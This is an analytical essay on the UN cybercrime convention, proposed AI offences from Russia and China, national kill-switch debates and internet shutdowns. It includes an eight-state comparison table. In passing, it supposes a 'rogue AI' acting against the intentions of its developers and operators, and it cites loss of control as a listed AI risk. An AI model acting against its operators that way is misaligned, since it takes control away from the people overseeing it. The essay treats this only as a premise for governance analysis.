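The list of signatories to the UN cybercrime convention is too varied to be a guide to which states support internet control. Russia, China, Iran, Uganda, France and the United Kingdom all signed on the first day, 25 October 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Germany and Canada followed in mid-2026, and the database dates India's signature to 25 September. The United States has not signed, as Propp (2026) points out in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*.

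### The proposed offences involving AI

Russia is now trying to restore what it lost. In June 2026 it submitted a draft protocol, a supplementary treaty that would add new crimes to the convention. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), the draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences over historical content and the criminal use of AI. It also covers any other intentional unlawful act that uses information technology and causes substantial harm. In August, China proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Its proposal could also make companies liable for providing technical support or payment services that they should have known criminals were using.

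These offences all concern people who misuse AI. Criminal law punishes intention, but a rogue AI acts against the intentions of its developers and operators. A prosecutor could charge a person who deliberately released such a system, but stopping the system would require a different law. As Anjum and Abdalla describe them, neither proposal would let a state disconnect a network.

The proposed offences could still affect shutdowns indirectly. Governments often say they cut the internet to prevent unrest, and Russia's draft would make organising mass unrest online an internationally recognised crime. A government could then claim that it had disconnected a city to stop a crime that the UN had told it to fight. China's offence would give governments a similar justification for blocking chatbots and platforms, because they could call any disputed video "false information" made with AI.

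Several governments oppose adding crimes so quickly. The United States calls the talks premature because the main treaty isn't in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The European Union first wants evidence of a gap in the law. Norway would exclude acts that technology doesn't materially change, and New Zealand argues that a new technology doesn't by itself justify a new treaty obligation. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention's wording is technologically neutral, so it already covers hacking with an AI. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly support a protocol but want limits on it.

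Negotiations open in Vienna on 18 January 2027. Even if they go well for Russia, members can consider adopting a protocol only after 60 states have joined the main convention, Antipov reports, and only three had joined by November. The treaty therefore probably won't provide any new legal cover for years.

### What states have asked for on AI itself

China's best-known position is that AI should remain "always under human control". The idea appeared in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026 that China had used the phrase again in its account of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the previous month. Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

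Almost any measure could serve the aim of human control, from an off switch in a laboratory to a national blackout. The phrase also leaves unclear which humans should have control. A Chinese official might think state control is enough, while a European judge might ask whether the people affected had any say. As a principle, it gives governments very little legal cover because it neither defines an emergency nor authorises a response. It could become more useful to them if negotiators copied it into a treaty without adding a definition or an authorisation.

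In September 2026, the United States took a more practical step, announcing a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. RAND's players had wanted a similar link to Beijing before any crisis. A channel doesn't oblige either side to disconnect anything, and it might expose a false alarm, since the government that receives a warning can ask for technical details and look for the same AI on its own networks. However, only two governments take part, and they may keep what they learn secret, so a Ugandan court, for example, could not use the channel to check a claim by Uganda's regulator.

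Trump has spoken as if stopping an AI would be simple. In September he said there will always be "something to stop them", which Axios took as a hint at kill-switch technology. Axios added that no single button can shut off AI.

The British government, by contrast, has rejected calls for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Members of the House of Lords called for these powers in September 2026, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office replied within days that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

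That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch, but a weaker reason not to have one, since it could still shut down a model running in a British data centre. Oddly, although Britain has declined this power over AI models, ministers can still disconnect people under the Communications Act 2003, by having a telecommunications network or service suspended in the interests of national security or public safety.

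Even Russia's planned AI law concentrates on developers. The bill, introduced in June 2026, would set security requirements for developers of "sovereign and national" large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*.

### Positions at the United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can discuss AI emergencies there, but they aren't negotiating a treaty. A panel of 40 experts supplies the evidence and has no regulatory role. According to Dickinson, the panel's preliminary report lists loss of control among the risks of AI and calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards.

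The United States and China, which control most AI computing power, disagree about how large a role the UN should have in governing AI. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China wants international bodies to have a larger role and has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither position is a request for disconnection powers. American opposition would make a strong UN emergency authority unlikely, unless a disaster changed minds in Washington as quickly as the attacks of September 2001 did.

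A state that wanted a disconnection clause might have a better chance of getting one through the UN's new permanent forum on the security of digital technology, which held its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026. Its agenda covers threats, international law and measures to build confidence between states, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. One of its working groups deals with emerging threats. But the forum decides by consensus, so Russia, China and the United States would all have to accept the wording.

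### Eight states compared

The table lists each state's use of shutdowns, laws, diplomacy and share of the computing power behind leading AI systems. The yearly figures are Access Now's counts for 2025.

| State | Use of shutdowns | Power in national law | Approval sought abroad | Control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 95, of which the regime imposed 76 | Ministry can suspend services in an emergency | No known campaign; had not signed the cybercrime convention by late September 2026 | Negligible |
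| India | 65 | Officials can suspend services for up to 15 days at a time | Refused the Dubai text; signed the convention after 11 months | Small |
| Russia | 19, with thousands of local cuts not in the count | FSB and Roskomnadzor can order cuts | Sponsored both codes; initiated the convention and drafted a protocol | Small |
| Iran | 11, then an 88-day shutdown in 2026 | Officials dispute who holds the authority | Signed the Dubai text and the convention | Negligible |
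| Uganda | Four-day election blackout in 2026 | Regulator orders licensed operators to disconnect | Signed the Dubai text and the convention | Negligible |
| China | 2, alongside constant censorship | Cabinet can restrict networks in designated areas | Sponsored both codes; proposed new AI offences | About 15% |
| United States | TikTok's 14-hour suspension | President can close networks under Section 706 | Refused the Dubai text and has not signed the convention | About 75% |
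| United Kingdom | No national shutdown | Ministers can have networks suspended | Refused the Dubai text; signed the convention but urges restraint on the protocol | Small |

All eight governments have some legal means of ordering a disconnection, including those that have never cut off their whole population. Having such a power is therefore weak evidence that a government is willing to use it. The conditions attached to the power are more informative. India's officials must publish their reasons, while Russia's FSB can rely on a secret decree.

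### Whether heavy users want a rogue-AI power

Requests for powers against rogue AI have come mainly from researchers, members of the US Congress and British peers, all in countries that rarely or never shut down the internet, and not from the states that do so most. Most of those making the requests want powers over AI companies.

The governments that shut down the internet most often do not consistently seek international approval for wider control of information. Myanmar and India, which had the most recorded shutdowns in 2025, neither sponsored the SCO's codes nor drafted the cybercrime convention. China and Russia, which campaigned most persistently for such approval, together accounted for about 7% of recorded shutdowns that year, though Russia's thousands of local cuts also make it a heavy user. Of the five countries with the most recorded shutdowns, Russia and Iran signed the convention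 on its first day, India signed late, and Myanmar and Pakistan had not signed by the end of September 2026.

Eight states are too few to establish a general rule, especially when the selection favours those with well-documented policies. Diplomatic records also don't include private requests, and a government may sign a treaty for reasons unrelated to controlling the internet, such as catching fraudsters.

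Governments that often shut down the internet may see no need to ask for new powers. No domestic court would stop Myanmar's regime from ordering a shutdown, and an international clause could impose new conditions, such as a duty to show evidence. Russia and China have another reason for caution, because their diplomacy rests on the claim that outsiders have no right to judge how a state runs its own networks. They could welcome a clause that let each government decide for itself when an AI was dangerous, but would probably resist one that let foreign experts inspect the evidence.

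Some states might want a clause for a more respectable reason. A government with few data centres can't switch off a dangerous AI that runs in Virginia, so it may want a treaty that obliges the United States to do so. Such a request would concern only computers in other countries. But if negotiators agreed to a general right to "disconnect", governments that already cut off their citizens could use that wording to justify doing so.

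The Vienna talks in January give Russia and China an early chance to ask for more, since both have already put AI on the agenda. An amendment recognising a government's right to suspend networks in response to an AI-related crime would be the first real sign that a frequent user of shutdowns wanted international approval for them on these grounds.
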